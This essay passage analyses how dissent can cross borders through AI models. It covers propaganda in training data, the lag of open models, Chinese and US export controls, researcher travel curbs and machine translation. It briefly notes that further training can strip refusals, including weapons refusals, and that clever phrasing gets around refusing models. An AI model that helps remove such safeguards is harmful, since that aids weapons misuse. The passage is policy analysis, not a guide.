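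The channels that let dissent cross borders also carry official doctrine. A Chinese reader who turns to an American model may get an answer partly shaped by the Publicity Department in Beijing, and the American company may not know it. This makes the model less independent of Beijing, but it keeps some independence. The American models that Pan and Xu tested in Chinese almost always answered, and a model can be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English and still be critical in both.

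Developers can try to remove such material. The team behind TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filtered its Russian text to reduce state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law punishes dissent on some subjects, such as gay rights, so the web contains mostly the official view. The paper also mentions a Latvian regulator's decisions to block sites linked to Russian state media. A developer who relies on such decisions replaces one government's influence with another's judgement about what to leave out. That may well be an improvement, but if all Western developers used the same list, they would share its mistakes.

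### Which kind of variety helps a dissenter

People can get many different answers from one model by asking in different ways, but prompts for originality had a limited effect on the 15 models Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The researchers asked the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most models would write and then do something else. Across twelve topics, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ones less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

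This kind of variety is most useful to a reader who already suspects something is missing. Someone who has never heard of an argument cannot ask for it by name, and most people probably ask once and accept the reply. A dissenter who wants to reach strangers therefore depends heavily on models' default answers.

If a government has banned a dissenter's argument, the dissenter first needs a capable model that will help with it at all. For this, variety between models matters more than variety within one, provided that different authorities control the models. One company can remove a subject from every style and persona its model offers, so a thousand possible answers from that model may give no more protection than one. A single foreign model that will discuss the subject is enough to keep the argument available, even if its answers vary little.

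Clever phrasing is a partial substitute. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. But people have to know there is something to look for, and developers can close a loophole once they notice it.

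## Whether models, people and arguments can cross between AI powers

A foreign model that will discuss a banned subject helps only people who can reach it. They can download it, use it online, or move to a country where it is available, and they may need a translator to understand its answers. During 2026 the American and Chinese governments tightened their control over downloads, online access and travel, mostly for security reasons that had little to do with anyone's opinions.

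### A model as a book printed abroad

Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* points out that neither the developer nor a government can take back an open-weight model once it has been published. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* adds that withdrawing one would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. Printers in London and Geneva protected Sarpi's history in much the same way.

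Model files are easier to smuggle than books. Customs officers who seized half the crates kept out half the books, but a single model file that gets through can be copied a thousand times, so officials who stop 99 attempts in 100 have achieved little. People can also run their own copy in private, whereas a company that hosts a model can see what its customers ask.

Running the largest models requires expensive hardware, however. A model with two trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes even when stored compactly, at half a byte per parameter. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can just hold it. Few individuals can afford such a server, and the United States allows H200 sales to China only under licence. A dissenter without one must use a smaller model or rent capacity from a hosting company, which a government can order to cut off service.

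A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Sarpi's history was as complete in 1719 as in 1619, but a model has no information about events after its training, and each new release leaves it further behind.

Books contain what their authors wrote, while a model from China may arrive with official answers and refusals built in. Someone with a copy can change how it responds by training it further, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2, but most people will probably use the model as it comes.

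The same freedom makes open models dangerous, because anyone who can train away a political refusal can also train away a refusal to help with a weapon. When the Biden administration introduced export controls on AI in January 2025, it cited chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, mass surveillance and human-rights abuses, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Yet Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) notes that the rule exempted models whose weights were already public, presumably because a licence can't control a file that anyone can already download. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

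### A few months behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

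The test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scores. If it had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November.

Even six months may be an underestimate of the gap. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and that leading companies do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in May the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months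 behind. In July CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6. The article describes Claude Opus 4.6 as about six months older, but it was released in early February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, a difference of closer to four months.

For most dissenters, a lag of four to eight months hardly matters. If last winter's best model could explain a banned argument, draft an essay and translate it, an open model that has just caught up can too. The lag matters more when the dissenter's opponent has better tools. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, even Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, trails the leading Western systems by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests. An exile could use it to write a pamphlet, but might have trouble using it to defend a website against a government's hackers.

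The more serious weakness is that nearly all the publishers are in one country. Transpacifica writes that Chinese laboratories provide practically all up-to-date open language models. National Law Review reports that Chinese models handle about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. It also reports that roughly 40 per cent of new adapted models on the sharing site Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so its figure probably overstates the Chinese share of all use.

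Western companies publish some models too. France's Mistral champions the practice, Google publishes its Gemma series, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. But gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, about 11 points below China's Kimi K2.6. Under the survival formula, several Chinese publishers provide less protection than their number suggests, because one ministry could stop them all from publishing.

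### Licences for publishing, bans on using

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of three tests.

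- **Training computation** of at least $10^{26}$ operations. The largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of that.
- **Size** of at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had reached it by October, among them Kimi K3.
- **Rank** in the global top ten. The draft names no official ranking, and a model could qualify on a single measure, such as use, safety or efficiency.

Training runs keep growing, so a test based on a fixed amount of computation will eventually cover quite ordinary models, whereas a test based on the top ten will stop covering a model once newer ones overtake it and it drops out of the ranking.

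The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so companies have a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final. In the meantime, exporters have to register. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open release.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This exception is generous to business customers, but it is the opposite of what a dissenter needs, because it leaves free the access that a Chinese company can monitor, alter or end, and restricts the access that it cannot.

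ChinaTalk thinks the controls on leading models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, though Xi Jinping treats protecting it as part of national security. The ministry calls the proposal targeted and says most AI technologies could still leave the country. The consultation was to run until 15 November. The proposal's effect will depend largely on whether officials then grant licences for open release routinely or rarely.

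The United States may also restrict the same models. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the White House favours banning particular Chinese open models on security grounds, rather than all of them. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions, though OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating such models. Both companies face cheaper Chinese competition, which is a reason to want the security evidence published, though the security argument could still be right. A ban would be easy to enforce against companies and hosting services, but much harder against someone who has already downloaded a model.

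Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either. Rival governments could then each stop the open release of such models without any agreement. Pluralism would lose little if they withheld only models that could help with weapons or large-scale hacking, but it would lose more if they restricted whichever model was most capable, regardless of what it could do.

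### Permission to use the best systems

Most people use the leading American models over the internet, and the supplier can cut off their access at any time. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it took both models offline. Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions when National Law Review described the episode later that month. Dawn reports that shortly after the June letter, OpenAI accepted that each customer for GPT-5.6, its newest model, would need the government's approval.

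The order reportedly relied on rules against helping foreign military intelligence, which is a serious concern with a system that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. But it cut off everyone abroad, including people with no military connection. The French order of 1783 that sent imported books through Paris was just as indiscriminate. Because the letter was secret, people outside the government could not check the reasons for the order. Nothing suggests that officials used it against critics, but a government that approves customers one by one could refuse a troublesome one without having to say why.

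Developers also restrict access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. Their reasons include the risk that a foreign army or a competitor will exploit the models. China also blocks many foreign services, so a reader there who wants to ask an American model about Liu Xiaobo has to get around both the company's restrictions and the government's.

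The European Commission gained a similar power on 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the European Union, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a company that does not comply. The security argument is that a single country could not deal alone with a model that threatened the whole Union. How much this power limits exchange depends on how broadly officials interpret "systemic risk". A recall would be far more effective against a hosted model than against one that Europeans had already downloaded.

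Controls on chips affect who can run a model. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres abroad. This is reasonable if one accepts the case for chip controls, since an export ban achieves little when the buyer can rent the same chips in another country.

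Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so the rule may leave American companies controlling more of the computing in those five countries. A Brazilian or Indonesian company would find it harder to get the machines to host a controversial open model itself. China also limits the trade. According to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Donald Trump has said that Beijing broadly refuses to let its companies buy the H200 because it wants them to develop their own chips.

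### Famous people find it hardest to leave

Vincenzo Viviani's fame brought him offers from two foreign kings, but fame can now make it harder for a Chinese AI researcher to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a Bloomberg report that officials had told some founders, researchers and executives to get approval before leaving the country. Officials choose people by how important they consider them to the country, whatever their rank or employer. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that certain executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval.

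China has reason to worry about losing its AI researchers. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ACS that American companies offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He also joked that the Chinese researchers who had recently gone home may have made "one way journeys". Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions may now leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important. Leaving early may suit an engineer, but an unknown dissenter has little to offer a foreign patron. When a state restricts their relatives, people have even more to lose by leaving, as Pierre Bayle learned when the French authorities jailed his brother.

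China has also published formal rules, in force since 15 September. Citizens who break the regulations on importing and exporting technology may lose the right to leave the country, and those who commit offences abroad may have to stay in China for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warns in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily. If the October draft becomes law, an engineer who publishes a large model without a licence would presumably break the export rules, and could then lose the right to leave.

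Companies have also struggled to leave. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore. When Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025, China reviewed the sale and had it reversed, and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the investigation. In ChinaTalk's view, the October draft would give China a firmer legal basis for such actions, so a company could not escape Chinese control by changing its address.

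The United States has become harder to enter and seems to attract fewer people. In September 2025 a presidential proclamation imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B visa applications for skilled workers from abroad, initially for a year. China introduced a "K visa" for young scientists and engineers the following month. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks people who write AI papers or produce inventions, datasets and models, and compares how many move into and out of each country.

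| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net flow, 2025 (12-month rolling average) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 |
| France | 18,820 | +0.1 |

America's net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022. The figures appear to be monthly averages, which would mean the country gained nearly 3,900 people a year at the peak and about 300 in 2025. Stanford HAI's online summary describes an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of people moving to the United States, but a net figure also falls when more people leave. The data don't cover China, so they can't show how many researchers move between the two leading powers. They suggest that Europe has not become the main alternative, since even Britain's gain is small and Germany lost slightly more people than it gained.

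Whether a dissenter has somewhere to go depends on their work. A writer needs a visa, an income and an internet connection. If an open model will help with the work, a small country that is not an AI power might serve as well as Basel did for Castellio. A researcher who wants to build a leading system along different lines has far fewer choices, because only a handful of countries have the chips. Such a researcher from China may also need permission to travel abroad.

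### A successor to Latin

Readers once spent years learning Latin to read foreign writers, but someone with a phone can now read a rough translation of a foreign article in seconds. A historian like P. C. Hooft, who wrote in Dutch and was not translated, could now have foreign readers the day he published.

Translation quality depends heavily on the language, because translation systems learn from existing text and small languages have much less of it online. In 2022 Meta released *No Language Left Behind*, an open-weight translation model covering 200 languages. It scored 44 per cent higher on average than the best earlier systems on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a machine's translation shares with a human's. Where the earlier translations were very poor, even an improvement that large can still leave them bad. The test sentences came from online news, travel guides and children's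 books, where the meaning is usually plain, whereas a dissenter may depend on irony, allusion or the exact sense of a word, as Koerbagh did when he argued over the biblical word for "devil". The model also leaves out most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, though most people speak one that it covers.

Latin also let a Neapolitan read the same words in a Dutch journal as every other reader. Someone who relies on machine translation usually cannot read the original, and so cannot tell whether the system has softened or omitted a passage. A company that hosts a translator can also change its translations from one day to the next, or under pressure from a government. A downloaded translator avoids that risk but keeps whatever slant it learned in training. That slant could come partly from state media, which Waight and colleagues found can slant models' answers.

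One protection is to compare translators under different control. Suppose three systems each soften a particular passage with a probability of 0.2. If they do so independently, all three will soften it less than 1 per cent of the time, so a reader who compares them will nearly always see at least one intact version. If they follow a common lead half the time, all three will soften it about 10 per cent of the time. Readers who know both languages can catch some of these cases, but they need a way to tell other readers.

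Governments can also restrict the technology for particular languages. ChinaTalk was surprised that the October draft covered minority languages, and thinks this control mainly serves state security. Good translation of China's minority languages, such as Tibetan and Uyghur, would help exiles who write in them reach foreign readers, but it would also help foreign intelligence services read private messages. Requiring a licence would protect those messages but make it harder for the exiles to reach foreign readers.

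### Channels between governments

In late September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced an official dialogue on AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The next meeting is due in November according to the Chinese statement, and by November according to the American one.

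Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to help the two countries prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. He later said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks.

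None of this is open to private individuals. A researcher cannot use the incident channel to report that a model's answers leave out a massacre, and neither government has promised to admit the other's books, models or critics. The dialogue could help private individuals indirectly by preventing a crisis that would make both governments close other channels. Shared testing methods could also lead both governments to restrict the same models, which would not harm pluralism if the tests concerned weapons, but would if they came to include "social stability".

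Good relations between rulers can be bad for exiles such as Campanella, who benefited from a quarrel between two crowns. At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Leaders who value such a friendship have less reason to annoy each other by sheltering each other's critics. But the summit did not end the dispute over chips, and both sides warned that technological rivalry could still strain relations.

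The table gives the state of each channel in late 2026.

| Channel | State in late 2026 | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Open models already published | Copies are widely available, but they age and the largest need costly hardware | Nobody completely; governments could ban them from companies and hosts |
| New open models | A few months behind the best closed ones, and mostly Chinese | China's Ministry of Commerce, through licences; the developers themselves |
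| Online access to leading models | Open to many foreigners, but the US cut off two models in June without notice | The developer, its government, the user's government, or the European Commission within the EU |
| Advanced chips | The US requires licences for China and, since November, for five other countries | The US Commerce Department; Beijing, for purchases by Chinese companies |
| Travel by AI researchers | China reportedly requires approval for an unknown number; the US gains far fewer people than in 2022 | The government at home, through exit rules; the host country, through visas |
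| Refuge for writers | Possible in many countries for those who can leave and get a visa | The government at home; every host country together |
| Machine translation | Fast and cheap, but weaker for small languages and hard for readers to check | The host of an online translator; nobody completely for a downloaded one |
| Official AI dialogue | Established in September, for governments only | Either government |
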